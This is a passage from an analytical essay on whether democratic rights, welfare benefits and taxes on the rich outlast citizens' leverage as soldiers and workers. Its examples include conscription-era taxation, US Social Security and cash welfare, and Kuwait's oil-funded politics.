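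Hemel suspects that power mattered more than persuasion. Armies needed more young men than the rich could supply, so ordinary families could demand a lot in return. Hemel also points out that the fairness argument would justify taxing everyone who stayed at home, not just the rich. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, provide some support for the power explanation. Using data on up to 18 countries, they find that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the resources to block the increase.

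Comparisons between countries may never settle whether war raised taxes through bargaining power or a sense of fairness. Tchaouchev (2025) argues in *The Costs of War* that they cannot isolate the reason, and looks instead at whether British places that lost more men demanded more progressive taxation. The reason matters for what happens when citizens lose their leverage. Taxes should be vulnerable as soon as armies shrink if they rest on bargaining power, but might last as long as people remember the sacrifice if they rest on a sense of fairness.

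### What happened after the draft

The table compares each country at about the time it stopped drafting people with the same country in the mid-2020s. The spending figures come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and include pensions, public health care and other benefits. The OECD's figures for the United States start in 1980.

| | United States (1973) | France (about 2000) | Germany (2011) |
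|---|---|---|---|
| Voting age in national elections | 18, unchanged | 18, unchanged | 18, unchanged |
| Public social spending as a share of GDP | 13% in 1980, about 20% now | About 28%, then about 31% | About 25%, then about 28% |
| Top rate of national income tax | 70%, then 37% | 53%, then 45% | 45%, unchanged |
| Top tax rate on wealth left to children | 77%, then 40% | 40%, then 45% | 30%, unchanged |

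When mass armies ended, no country took the vote from men it no longer needed as soldiers or raised its voting age again. The weakening of the US Voting Rights Act since 2013 had nothing to do with the draft. Britons have kept the vote for more than 65 years since conscription ended, and Britain lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, nine years after its last call-up. Germany lowered the age for European elections to 16 in 2022.

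Social spending grew in all three countries, but it can grow even while benefits become less generous for each person, because rich countries have more pensioners than they used to and their health care costs more. Germany cut the future value of its state pensions in the early 2000s, and France raised its minimum pension age from 60 to 62 in 2010. The United States cut cash welfare for poor families in the 1990s even as total social spending grew.

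The pattern is less clear for taxes on the rich. Only the United States fits the idea that these taxes fall once the draft ends. Congress cut the top income tax rate to 50 per cent from 1982 and to 28 per cent by 1988, then partly reversed the cut. It also exempted more estates from the estate tax, which applied to estates above $60,000 in 1973 (about $450,000 in today's money) and applies only to those above $15 million in 2026.

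France's income tax rate fell to 40 per cent in 2006, but the same reform abolished a 20 per cent allowance, so the real cut was smaller than it appears. The rate later rose again, and France raised its top inheritance tax rate after the draft ended. Germany made its big income tax cuts while it still had conscripts, lowering the top rate from 53 per cent in the late 1990s to 42 per cent in 2005.

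The mismatch between conscription and taxes on the wealthy is even clearer in Sweden. It abolished inheritance tax in the mid-2000s and suspended conscription in 2010. It brought back conscription in 2017 but not the inheritance tax, and in 2020 it abolished an extra tax on high incomes.

### How long the war taxes lasted

The lag between the end of mass armies and the fall in top tax rates is better measured from 1945, when governments stopped needing millions of soldiers, than from the end of the draft. By that measure, it was about 35 years in the United States and Britain. The top American income tax rate stayed above 90 per cent for most of the 1950s and was still 70 per cent in 1981. Britain's top rate on earnings was 83 per cent until Margaret Thatcher's government cut it to 60 per cent in 1979.

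Scheve and Stasavage's results allow a rough estimate of how quickly wartime increases in top rates faded across all 20 countries. In one version of their analysis, a country with an unusually high top rate kept 79 per cent of its gap with the other countries after five years. At that pace, half of a wartime increase would be gone in about 15 years and four-fifths in about 35. In another version the figure is 69 per cent, which would halve the increase in nine or ten years. These calculations measure how fast a country moved back towards the others, so they miss any fall that happened everywhere at once, including much of the fall after 1980.

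Hemel regards the survival of high tax rates as a problem for both explanations. The American rate exceeded 90 per cent for about a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70 per cent just as more troops were leaving for Vietnam. Many of the rich men paying it had fought in the Second World War, so it is hard to see the tax as a substitute for fighting. Hemel suggests that inertia may have kept rates high, though nobody has shown this.

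Scheve and Stasavage doubt that worry about economic growth was what eventually overcame the inertia, because opponents of high taxes had been warning about growth since the nineteenth century. They also find no link between a country's controls on moving money abroad and its top income tax rate. Genschel and colleagues (2023), who study inheritance tax in 87 countries over about two centuries, add that money also moved freely across borders in the nineteenth century, so capital flight cannot fully explain the tax's recent decline.

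Scheve and Stasavage's explanation is that the case for equal sacrifice lost its force. Members of Parliament and Congress invoked it much less often as the wars receded, and supporters of high taxes were left arguing that the rich could afford them. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, another review of the book, attributes the change to fading memories of the wars. If that is right, this is the best evidence so far for Leicht's thick veneer. The timing fits, since by 1980 most working-age adults were too young to have fought in the Second World War. But the timing also fits another explanation, the inflation and slow growth of the 1970s, which discredited many post-war policies at once.

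### Why votes lasted longer than taxes

Optimists can fairly argue that the vote, citizens' most important protection, has outlived its military purpose. A young man in Britain or America today has the same vote as one who faced the draft, and in most countries nobody influential proposes to take it away. If governments had kept universal suffrage only to fill their armies, at least a few would probably have tried to restrict it by now.

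The difficulty is that these citizens were still useful as workers. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that money comes from people's work. In late 1995, strikes shut down the French railways for weeks, and the government dropped its plan to cut public-sector pensions. President Chirac announced the end of conscription about two months later, so French people were losing their leverage as soldiers while they still had it as workers.

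Citizens also kept some military leverage. The United States still needs well over a million people in its armed forces and has to pay enough to attract them. American men must still register for a possible draft, and Germany suspended conscription without abolishing it. A government that may need a mass army again has a reason to maintain good relations with the people who would serve in it.

War may not have created many of these protections in the first place. Germany introduced sickness insurance, accident insurance and old-age pensions in peacetime in the 1880s. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and built one of the world's most generous welfare states, though it kept a large conscript army. If war was not the cause, the survival of benefits after the draft ended is weak evidence about whether protections last once citizens lose the leverage that secured them.

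The doubts about a military origin are weakest for taxes on the rich. Scheve and Stasavage's *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) finds that without a mass war, neither universal suffrage nor left-wing government brought large increases in progressivity. Juliana Londoño Vélez, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), also finds that progressive income tax came from the demands of war and not from democracy. As the sceptics would predict, these taxes shrank most, while the vote and social spending, which had other support, held up better.

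The difference in cost to the rich may also matter. High tax rates took money directly from a small group with a strong incentive to lobby against them, whereas universal suffrage costs the rich little if voters do not tax them heavily. The fall in top rates may have made the vote safer, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's semiconsolidated democracies, although nobody seriously feared a coup in the United States or Britain in 1980.

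### The return of conscription

European governments have again wanted more soldiers since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Croatia voted in 2025 to bring back conscription, and Denmark extended its draft to women the same year. Austria's government wants to lengthen service from six months to nine, according to *Austria plans to extend military service in light of Ukraine war* (Murphy, 2026). *Europe's hollowed-out armies* (Euronews, 2026) describes a race to find 100,000 soldiers.

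Germany is trying to staff its military with volunteers. Its new military service law took effect in January 2026 and requires 18-year-old men to fill in a questionnaire about their willingness to serve, but parliament would have to vote again before anyone could be drafted. In June 2026 the lawmaker Thomas Röwekamp said the draft might have to return as early as July 2027, according to Europe Sun's *Germany could bring back conscription next year*, a reprint from the Russian state outlet RT. In October parliament began considering a bill that would allow compulsory call-ups of reservists, as Hausding (2026) explains in *Reservistendienst in der Bundeswehr soll neu geregelt werden*.

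Young Germans have gained some leverage from this. The government offers volunteers about €2,600 a month before tax and help with the cost of a driving licence. Applications for conscientious objector status also rose in 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Anzahl der Anträge auf Kriegsdienstverweigerung angestiegen* (2026).

These plans are unlikely to bring another age of wartime taxation. Germany wants to increase its active soldiers from 186,000 to 260,000 by the mid-2030s, or about 0.3 per cent of its population. With the planned 200,000 reservists, the total would still be less than 0.6 per cent. Londoño Vélez counts a war as mass mobilisation only if more than 2 per cent of the population serves, which for Germany would mean about 1.7 million people.

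Drones have changed what soldiers do but have not removed the need for them. By 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine, and a few well-equipped people could defend ground that once required many more. Ukraine was making millions of drones a year. Yet it lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in 2024, and still had nearly 900,000 people in its armed forces in early 2025. Drones need crews, mechanics and supplies, and soldiers still have to occupy the ground that drones help to win.

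Onorato and colleagues argue that weapons that strike accurately from a distance should make mass armies less attractive. That may hold when only one side has these weapons or when the war is short. In Ukraine, both sides have them and neither has been able to win quickly, and a long war requires armies to keep replacing the soldiers they lose. Citizens will keep some military leverage as long as armies depend on them, but they could lose it if machines became able to hold ground and maintain themselves.

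## Social Security and cash welfare in the United States

American workers lost much of their bargaining power in the same decades that governments gave up mass armies. About a third of employees belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, a fifth in 1983 and a tenth in 2025. If public benefits had depended on organised labour, they should have shrunk as union membership fell.

Two programmes that Congress created in the Social Security Act of 1935 support different answers to the question of how long democracies protect people without economic leverage. Social Security, the public pension for retired workers, is now the federal government's largest programme. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) paid cash to poor parents, most of them single mothers, until Congress replaced it in 1996 with a much smaller programme.

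| | Social Security | AFDC |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | A tax on wages, shared by workers and employers | General federal and state taxes |
| Who set the benefit | Congress, by one national formula | Each state |
| Protection from inflation | Automatic since 1975 | None |
| Recipients in 1996 | About 44 million, including survivors and disabled workers | About 12.6 million, two-thirds of them children |

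### How a benefit creates its own defenders

Unions and left-wing parties had done much to build public benefits, so many scholars expected governments to cut them once those groups weakened. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996) that taking a benefit away is politically different from granting it. A cut hurts particular people, who notice it, while the savings are spread thinly over all taxpayers. Voters also react more strongly to losses than to gains.

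A large programme also produces new organisations. The pension did much to create pensioners' groups, which had played little part in its introduction. By the late 1980s AARP, the main American association for older people, had 28 million members and more than a hundred staff working on legislation. Doctors, nurses and others who earn their living from public programmes also have reason to resist cuts.

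Pierson examined Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden from the 1970s to the early 1990s. Britain was the hardest test, because Margaret Thatcher's government wanted to cut benefits and faced few constitutional obstacles. Union membership there fell from over 55 per cent of workers in 1979 to 35 per cent in 1993. Yet spending on health, education, housing and cash benefits, adjusted for the business cycle, fell only from 26.1 per cent of national income in 1979 to 25.6 per cent in 1990. Thatcher was far more successful at weakening the unions and selling state-owned companies.

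Pierson's theory does not imply that benefits can survive when recipients have no leverage. Pensioners cannot strike, but they can vote, and about three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over did so in 2024, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. Although Social Security lost the backing of strong unions, it gained tens of millions of recipients who would vote against politicians who cut their benefits.

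### Two attempts on Social Security

In 1981 President Reagan proposed a steep and almost immediate cut in the pensions of people who retired at 62. The Senate, which Reagan's own party controlled, voted 96 to 0 against penalising early retirees. But the pension fund was running out of money, and by early 1983 it was months from being unable to pay full benefits. Republicans were too worried about the next election to act without the Democrats, so the two parties worked through a joint commission. Pierson argues that this arrangement ruled out radical reform from the start.

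The resulting law did cut pensions, though few voters felt it at the time. Congress delayed that year's inflation increase by six months and raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, beginning with people who turned 62 in 2000. Someone who claims at 62 now gets 70 per cent of a full pension instead of 80 per cent. Congress also began to tax the benefits of single retirees with incomes above $25,000 and couples above $32,000. It has never raised these thresholds, and the share of recipients who pay the tax grew from about a tenth at first to nearly half by the early 2020s. The 1983 law fits Pierson's theory that politicians who cut benefits will share the blame and make the losses hard to see. It also shows that a programme can keep its name, formula and popularity while becoming less generous.

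In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed a more ambitious change that would have let workers under 55 put up to 4 percentage points of their payroll tax into personal investment accounts in return for a smaller public pension. Older people would have lost nothing, which should have divided the opposition, but AARP and the Democrats fought the plan, and neither house of Congress voted on it.

Fear of the voters probably did more to stop the plan than the rules that make every large change difficult in the American system. The Republicans had 55 Senate seats and would have needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the usual way for a minority to block a bill. But they also had a majority in the House, which has no filibuster, and their leaders did not bring the plan to a vote there either.

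### The end of cash welfare

Congress moved some of AFDC's most sympathetic recipients to Social Security early on, in 1939, by adding pensions for the widows and children of insured workers. Over time this left AFDC mainly with mothers who were divorced, separated or had never married. AFDC was originally meant to let mothers stay at home with their children, but by the mid-1990s more than 60 per cent of married mothers with children under six had jobs, and many of them saw no reason to pay other mothers to stay at home.

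AFDC had lost much of its value before Congress abolished it. In the typical state, the maximum payment for a family of three rose from about $184 a month in 1970 to about $389 in 1996. Prices nearly quadrupled over the same period, so the real value fell by almost half. State governments could reduce the real value simply by leaving the payment unchanged as prices rose. Food stamps, which rose with prices, made up some of the loss. Pierson notes that AFDC lost more value under President Carter, a Democrat, than under Reagan, because inflation was higher in the 1970s.

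In January 1996 Pierson doubted that Republicans would find much public tolerance for "sharp cuts in social programs". That August President Clinton, a Democrat, signed a law that abolished AFDC. It had passed the House by 328 to 101 and the Senate by 78 to 21. The law faced the same constitutional obstacles that had helped protect Social Security, but few politicians wanted to use them to block it.

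The replacement, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), gives the states a fixed $16.5 billion a year. States must impose work requirements on parents who receive assistance (CLASP, *Thirty Years of Temporary Assistance for Needy Families*, 2026), and they can spend the money on many things besides cash aid. Federal money can support a family for no more than five years. The grant has lost half its value in 30 years because Congress has never raised it to match inflation, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that campaigns for more generous aid. Cash payments to families fell from nearly $28 billion in 1997 to $8.4 billion in 2024, in 2025 dollars (CLASP, 2026).

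CBPP's *TANF Is a Vital Resource for People Facing Hardship* compares the number of families on cash welfare with the number of families with children in poverty.

| Year | Families receiving cash aid per 100 in poverty |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 82 |
| 1996 | 68 |
| 2001 | 41 |
| 2006 | 31 |
| 2023 | 21 |

These ratios are not exact percentages, because some families who receive cash are above the poverty line. But their fall since 1996 means that families who stayed poor became much less likely to get help. The most common defence of the 1996 law is that the rolls shrank because mothers found work. Many did, especially in the late 1990s, but this does not explain the fall in the ratios, because a family that earned its way out of poverty would drop out of both the number on the programme and the number in poverty. At the 1996 rate, the programme would have reached more than 2 million additional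 families in 2023. That year, there were 65 families on the programme for every 100 in poverty in California, compared with two in Texas and two in Arkansas.

Other help for poor families grew even as the country became much less willing to give cash to parents with no earnings. CLASP reports that child poverty has fallen since 1996 if the measure includes benefits such as food aid. In 2023, food stamps, now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, reached 42 million people a month and cost about $113 billion, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025).

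Some programmes for the poor have lasted. The 1935 law also paid for aid to poor old people, which Congress combined in 1972 with aid for poor people who were blind or disabled. The new programme, Supplemental Security Income, has payments that rise with inflation every year. Its recipients are poor and few of them ever paid much tax, but the public does not expect them to work. This suggests that AFDC was vulnerable mainly because its recipients were adults whom most voters thought should have jobs. Even so, inflation has made Supplemental Security Income harder to qualify for, because a single person with more than $2,000 in savings cannot receive it and that limit has not changed since 1989.

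### Cuts that spending figures miss

Later researchers found many more cuts than Pierson had, so AFDC may not have been an isolated exception to his rule. The main difficulty was measuring the cuts, because total spending can grow while each person gets less.

Korpi and Palme (2003), in *New Politics and Class Politics in the Context of Austerity and Globalization*, measured people's legal entitlements in 18 rich countries from 1975 to 1995. They found that these entitlements had declined after a long period of growth, with significant cuts in several countries. They also found that which parties governed still made a difference after accounting for economic conditions, globalisation and constitutional obstacles, whereas Pierson had thought the strength of the left was becoming less important.

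Korpi and Palme's data come at five-year intervals, which makes it hard to match a cut to the government that made it. Allan and Scruggs (2004), in *Political Partisanship and Welfare State Reform in Advanced Industrial Societies*, compiled annual figures for 18 countries between 1975 and 1999. For each year they calculated what share of an average production worker's take-home pay a sick or unemployed person would receive in after-tax benefits over the first six months. They averaged the results for a single worker and a married worker with two children.

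| | Share of take-home pay replaced by unemployment benefit, 1975 | 1985 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 62.5% | 35% | 32% |
| United States | 63% | 67% | 57.5% |
| Sweden | 79% | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Italy | 13% | 9% | 46.5% |

By 1999, 11 of the 18 countries had cut unemployment benefit by at least five percentage points from its peak, and eight had cut it by more than ten. Allan and Scruggs found that the party in power still had a considerable effect. When Pierson judged Britain's welfare state to be battered but intact, the country's unemployment benefit had roughly halved in a decade. He later accepted that he had underestimated the British cuts.

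These findings show that benefits for working-age people without work fared worse than pensions. They don't overturn the case for pensions, which Allan and Scruggs left out because today's pension usually reflects decisions made many years ago. Korpi (2003), in *Welfare State Regress in Western Europe*, also counts the return of mass unemployment as a major loss, since governments after the Second World War had promised jobs as well as benefits, and the promise of jobs lapsed without any repeal.

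In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, the political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004) reviewed American social policy since the 1970s, including the workplace health insurance and pensions that the government subsidises through the tax system. He found that even careful studies of entitlements can miss losses through drift, which occurs when a programme is not updated as circumstances change. His most important point was that drift is often deliberate. Opponents of a popular programme do not need the votes to repeal it if they can block updates.

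One of Hacker's examples is the failed health reform of the early 1990s. As fewer employers offered insurance and costs rose, President Clinton's supporters tried to extend coverage, but businesses and conservatives defeated them. The defeat would not appear in a list of cuts to public programmes, but many families were less secure than before. Similarly, workplace pensions that promised a fixed income for life became less common, although Congress never voted to abolish them. About 38 per cent of private-sector workers were earning one in 1980, but only about 11 per cent were by 2023. Most of the rest had either savings accounts whose value depends on the stock market or nothing.

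Hacker's evidence is stronger on workplace benefits than on people's incomes. He argued that family incomes had become much less stable since the 1970s, but the Congressional Budget Office later found in government earnings records that the variability of workers' pay had changed little since the early 1980s. It is also hard to say when inaction counts as a cut. Nobody had promised health insurance to every American in 1970, so the failure to provide it in 1994 did not take away a right.

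In *Layering and Drift*, written in July 2005 as Bush's plan was failing, the political scientist Henry Farrell used Hacker's argument to warn the left not to be too confident that Social Security would last. Obstacles that stop opponents from abolishing a programme also stop its supporters from repairing it. Automatic inflation increases have protected Social Security from the kind of drift that ruined AFDC, but the programme's income has no equally automatic protection.

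### What a legal guarantee adds

Workers have no contractual or property right to future Social Security benefits, though many Americans believe they have earned their pension and therefore own it. The Supreme Court decided this by five votes to four in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, had paid Social Security taxes for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him because he had been a member of the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension of $55.60 a month under a law passed two years earlier. The Court reasoned that Congress had reserved the power to change or repeal any part of the 1935 Social Security Act, and that the Constitution forbids only cuts that are completely arbitrary.

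AFDC recipients won stronger protection in court than Social Security recipients did. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer a family a hearing before they stop its welfare payments. Six years later it refused to extend that right to people receiving Social Security disability benefits. The hearings helped families challenge officials who misapplied the rules, but they could not stop Congress from changing the rules. The 1996 law that replaced AFDC states that it does not entitle any individual or family to assistance, while Social Security has lasted despite its weaker protection in court.

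Public employees in Michigan had a much stronger guarantee. The state constitution of 1963 makes their pensions a contractual obligation that state and local governments may not reduce. But Detroit lost more than 60 per cent of its population between 1950 and 2013, along with most of the tax revenue meant to pay for the pensions. In July 2013 the city filed for bankruptcy with debts of about $18 billion. That December a federal judge, Steven Rhodes, ruled that the state constitution made the pensions contractual obligations, which a court can reduce under federal bankruptcy law.

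Retired city workers outside the police and fire departments lost 4.5 per cent of their pensions and all future increases for inflation. Retired police officers and firefighters kept their full pensions but lost more than half of their yearly increases. The city also cut most of its spending on retirees' health care, which the constitution did not mention. Earlier proposals would have cut some pensions by about a third. Charitable foundations, the state and the city's art museum averted those larger cuts by agreeing to provide about $816 million over 20 years, in a deal that also kept the museum's collection from being sold to pay creditors.

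The constitutional guarantee helped Detroit's retirees in the bargaining even after they had lost the argument in court. They could have spent years appealing, and the state required them to give up their lawsuits in exchange for its contribution. A similar clause gave more protection in Illinois, where the state's supreme court used it in 2015 to strike down a law that cut state employees' pensions, although the pension funds were more than $100 billion short. American states cannot file for bankruptcy, so Illinois could not use federal law to override its constitution and had to keep paying.

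These cases are hard to compare because Detroit was almost out of money and the federal government never has been. But they suggest that a legal guarantee is most useful when a government can pay and would prefer not to. Social Security has lasted without such a guarantee because so many people would punish Congress for a large cut.

### A pension paid for out of wages

Automation could threaten Social Security even if every voter still supported it. The program's main source of money is a 12.4 per cent tax on wages up to $184,500 a year in 2026, split equally between worker and employer. The tax does not apply to investment income or company profits.

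The system is already short of money, mainly because the population is ageing. Its costs have exceeded its tax revenue since 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026), and it has covered the gap from savings built up after the 1983 reform. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that the retirement fund will run out in 2032, when its continuing income will cover 78 per cent of benefits. The law does not allow the fund to borrow, so benefits would then fall by 22 per cent without any vote in Congress. That would take about $450 a month from today's average retirement pension of roughly $2,070. The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026) reports that the cut could affect more than 70 million people.

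Congress will probably prevent most of this cut, because the money is due to run out in the last quarter of a presidential election year and the 1983 deadline led to a deal. But the gap is now much larger. Over the next 75 years it equals 4.42 per cent of taxable wages, the largest in nearly half a century, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026). Unlike the miners' pensions, full Social Security benefits after 2032 will depend on Congress passing a new law.

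The table uses a simplified example to show what would happen if wages fell as a share of income. Total income is 100 and wages start at 60. At that level, the tax on wages raises 7.44, just enough to cover pensions. The example holds the cost of pensions fixed and ignores the upper limit on taxable wages.

| | Starting point | Wages halve | Wages collapse, economy grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
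| Total income | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| Revenue from a 12.4% payroll tax | 7.44 | 3.72 | 0.74 |
| Share of pensions it can pay | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Payroll tax needed to pay them in full | 12.4% | 24.8% | 124% |
| Tax on all income needed to pay them in full | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.7% |

In the last column, the country is ten times richer and could pay every pension with a tax of less than 1 per cent on all income. A payroll tax could not raise enough, because the rate would have to exceed 100 per cent. Congress would need to find a new source of money, as it did when it used general taxation to rescue the miners' pensions, and it would have to act against the wishes of whoever received the other 994 units of income.

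The real formula would also reduce what the system owes. It bases a new retiree's pension on past earnings, adjusted for growth in average wages, so lower pay would eventually mean lower pensions. That would help balance the accounts at new retirees' expense. People who had retired before wages fell would keep their full pensions, with increases for inflation, and could receive far more than their children ever would.

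### Benefits for people who work

Most workers need about ten years of employment to qualify for a Social Security pension. Unemployment insurance requires recent work and usually lasts six months or less. The Earned Income Tax Credit, one of the main sources of cash for poor families since the 1990s, goes only to people with earnings. In 2024 such tax credits lifted 6.8 million people above the poverty line, while Social Security lifted 28.7 million, according to the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (2025).

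Politicians can relax these rules quickly when nobody blames the unemployed for losing their jobs. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to the self-employed. The Senate vote was 96 to 0. In 2021 Congress also raised the child tax credit and paid it in full to parents with no earnings, and child poverty fell to a record low.

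The special unemployment programmes ended in September 2021, and the larger child credit expired at the end of that year. Senator Manchin, who had fought for the miners' pensions, refused to support extending the credit and wanted a work requirement for parents. Child poverty has since been more than double its 2021 level. The credit went to tens of millions of families, so Pierson's theory would predict a strong defence of it. But six months of payments probably gave recipients too little time to organise or to start thinking of the money as theirs.

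The latest rule change ties public benefits more closely to work. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, had never had a national work requirement. The budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 requires one by 1 January 2027 for most adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify under the programme's expansion in the 2010s. They must show that they spend at least 80 hours a month in work, training or community service, study at least half-time, or earn at least $580 a month. Exempt groups include parents of children aged 13 or under and people with serious health problems. States can start earlier, and the health secretary can give some until the end of 2028. The Congressional Budget Office expects the requirement to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034.

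Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018. About 18,000 people lost their coverage within months, before a federal judge stopped it. The health economist Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found no increase in employment, and more than 95 per cent of the people they surveyed in the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Many had not heard of the rule or could not manage the online reporting. People can therefore lose a benefit they are still legally entitled to because they cannot prove their eligibility every month.

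Under full automation, far fewer people could meet the work requirement by working, though they could still volunteer or study. The 2025 law lets states request an exemption for people in counties where unemployment is at least 8 per cent or one and a half times the national average. But the official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If most people had stopped looking because there were no jobs, the rate could be too low for the exemption to apply.

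## Oil states: Kuwait, Norway and the cross-country record

Oil usually supplies about nine-tenths of the Kuwaiti government's revenue, and citizens pay no income tax, so public benefits do not depend on a tax on wages the way American Social Security does. Foreigners, who make up about 70 per cent of the population and cannot vote, do most of the work outside government. About four-fifths of employed Kuwaitis work for the state, which hires many of them mainly to share out the oil money.

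Writers on AI cite oil states more often than any other precedent, because these governments can support themselves without taxing people's work. Kuwait is evidence that political rights do not depend only on economic leverage. Its ruler agreed to an elected assembly in 1962, sixteen years after the country began to export oil, and the assembly was open for about 50 of the 61 years after its first election.

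### How oil can free a government from its people

A barrel of oil that costs $10 to produce and sells for $70 earns $60 in rent, which economists define as income above the cost of production. In 1970 Hussein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, used the term "rentier state" for a government that receives large rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi later added that the money must go directly to the state and that only a few people can be involved in producing it. Coffee and cotton exports do not create rentier states, because growing these crops takes many workers and most of the money goes to private sellers.

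*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) traces the argument to early modern England and France, where monarchs who tried to raise taxes met demands for representation. A government with enough oil income does not need to tax its people. Untaxed citizens have less reason to demand representation, and they cannot pressure the government by refusing to pay.

The government can spend oil money on jobs and subsidies, which gives people who might have wanted a different regime something to lose. This spending may also keep opponents from organising, since business owners who depend on state contracts are unlikely to challenge the state. Scholars disagree about whether rulers intended this effect. Kiren Aziz Chaudhry argues that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions, while Ruth First found no consistent policy against an independent business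 class in Libya.

Oil may also hold back democracy without buying citizens' consent, because it pays for soldiers and police. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the Republic of Congo's government built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. A country can also grow rich on oil without educating many people or giving them specialised jobs, so its workers may never acquire the skills and bargaining power that helped workers elsewhere.

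The tax part of the argument depends on taxpayers demanding representation in return. The political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence of this in the Middle East, where heavy taxes had provoked revolts but not pressure for democracy. If Waterbury is right, oil took less leverage away from most people in the region than the theory implies, although Kuwait's merchants had a lot of leverage to lose.

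### The merchants and the oil cheque

Before oil, Kuwait was a small port that depended on pearls, shipping and trade. The Al Sabah family had ruled it since the eighteenth century, and their revenue came largely from customs duties and contributions from the merchants. If a ruler asked for too much, the merchants could leave with their boats and crews. In 1910 some of the richest pearl merchants moved to Bahrain to protest new taxes, and the ruler dropped the taxes to get them back.

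*Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), by the political scientist Jill Crystal, is the standard account of what happened to this leverage. In 1921 the merchants persuaded a new ruler to accept a council of advisers, but it soon stopped meeting. In 1938 the leading families elected a 14-member assembly, which took control of much of the administration. After six months it asked the ruler to hand over his income from the foreign oil company, and he dissolved it. The company had only just found oil, but its payments for drilling rights had already given him an income the merchants did not control.

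Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, and its oil revenue grew from less than $1 million that year to about $170 million in 1953. Crystal argues that the merchants then gave up their claim to a share in government in return for a share of the money. The state bought their land at generous prices, gave them contracts, and required foreign companies to sell through Kuwaiti agents. The ruling family mostly stayed out of the merchants' businesses. Like the American coal miners of 1950, the merchants accepted payment for giving up the power to obstruct.

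The merchants' political gains had been fragile even while the ruler depended on the merchants, so we cannot say much about how long those gains would have lasted without that leverage. Their economic privileges lasted far longer, and several of the old merchant families are still among the richest in Kuwait.

### An assembly created after the oil

Kuwait became independent from Britain on 19 June 1961. Six days later the prime minister of Iraq, which had more than twenty times Kuwait's population, declared that Kuwait belonged to Iraq. British troops landed to defend Kuwait, and forces from other Arab countries later replaced them.

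The emir, Abdullah al-Salim, then held an election for a body to write a constitution, and he approved its draft in November 1962. The political scientist Michael Herb thinks the Iraqi threat explains why Kuwait got a strong assembly while other small, oil-rich Gulf monarchies did not. The emir needed Kuwaitis to prefer his rule to Iraq's, and he needed foreign governments to treat Kuwait as a real country. Crystal puts more weight on domestic politics, since an assembly could help the emir find allies outside the old merchant families. The emir may also have liked the idea of an assembly, having presided over the merchants' assembly in 1938.

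According to Herb, Kuwaitis still had leverage even though the state did not need their taxes and needed little of their work, because they could withhold their loyalty when a larger neighbour wanted to take the country. We could miss this leverage if we looked only at wages and tax receipts.

Kuwait's assembly had 50 elected members, and cabinet ministers could vote in it too. It could reject laws, question ministers and remove them one at a time. The emir chose the prime minister and could dissolve the assembly, but he then had to hold an election within two months. Women could not vote until 2005, and only about 81,000 men were eligible in 1992. Still, the assembly had real power, and in January 2006 it voted to remove a new emir who was too ill to rule.

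### Closed in 1976, 1986 and 2024

In August 1976 Kuwait's emir dissolved the assembly and suspended the rule that required a new election. Its members had been criticising the government, and the civil war in Lebanon had made Gulf rulers nervous about open political conflict. The emir promised to settle the constitution's future within four years. By then a revolution had overthrown the shah of Iran, another oil-rich monarch, and Iran and Iraq were at war. Kuwait's rulers had new reasons to seek popular support. They redrew the electoral districts to help their tribal allies, then held an election in February 1981. This attempt at capture only partly worked, because the new assembly refused to accept constitutional changes that would have weakened it.

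The emir closed the assembly for the second time in July 1986. Oil prices had collapsed, the Iran-Iraq war had brought bombings to Kuwait, and the assembly had forced out the justice minister, a member of the ruling family, over the aftermath of a stock market crash. Danger from abroad did not always help the assembly, since this time it gave the emir a reason to close it.

In 1989 and 1990 thousands of Kuwaitis signed petitions for the assembly's return and met at weekly gatherings, which the police broke up. The emir offered a weaker council instead. In August 1990 Iraq invaded. The Iraqis looked for opposition politicians to run a client government, but none would do it. That October, at a meeting in Saudi Arabia, the exiled ruling family promised to restore the constitution, and the opposition pledged its loyalty. The United States, which led the war to free Kuwait in early 1991, also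 pressed for elections, and Kuwait held them in October 1992.

Nothing comparable has yet ended the third closure of Kuwait's assembly. Emir Mishal al-Ahmad came to power in December 2023, after years of quarrels between ministers and assembly members. Kuwaitis voted in four general elections between December 2020 and April 2024. On 10 May 2024, before the newest assembly had met, the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He and his cabinet now make the laws. Three weeks later he named a crown prince without the assembly approval that the constitution requires. As of 2026, Kuwait still has no elected assembly, and the emir's order allows this to continue until May 2028.

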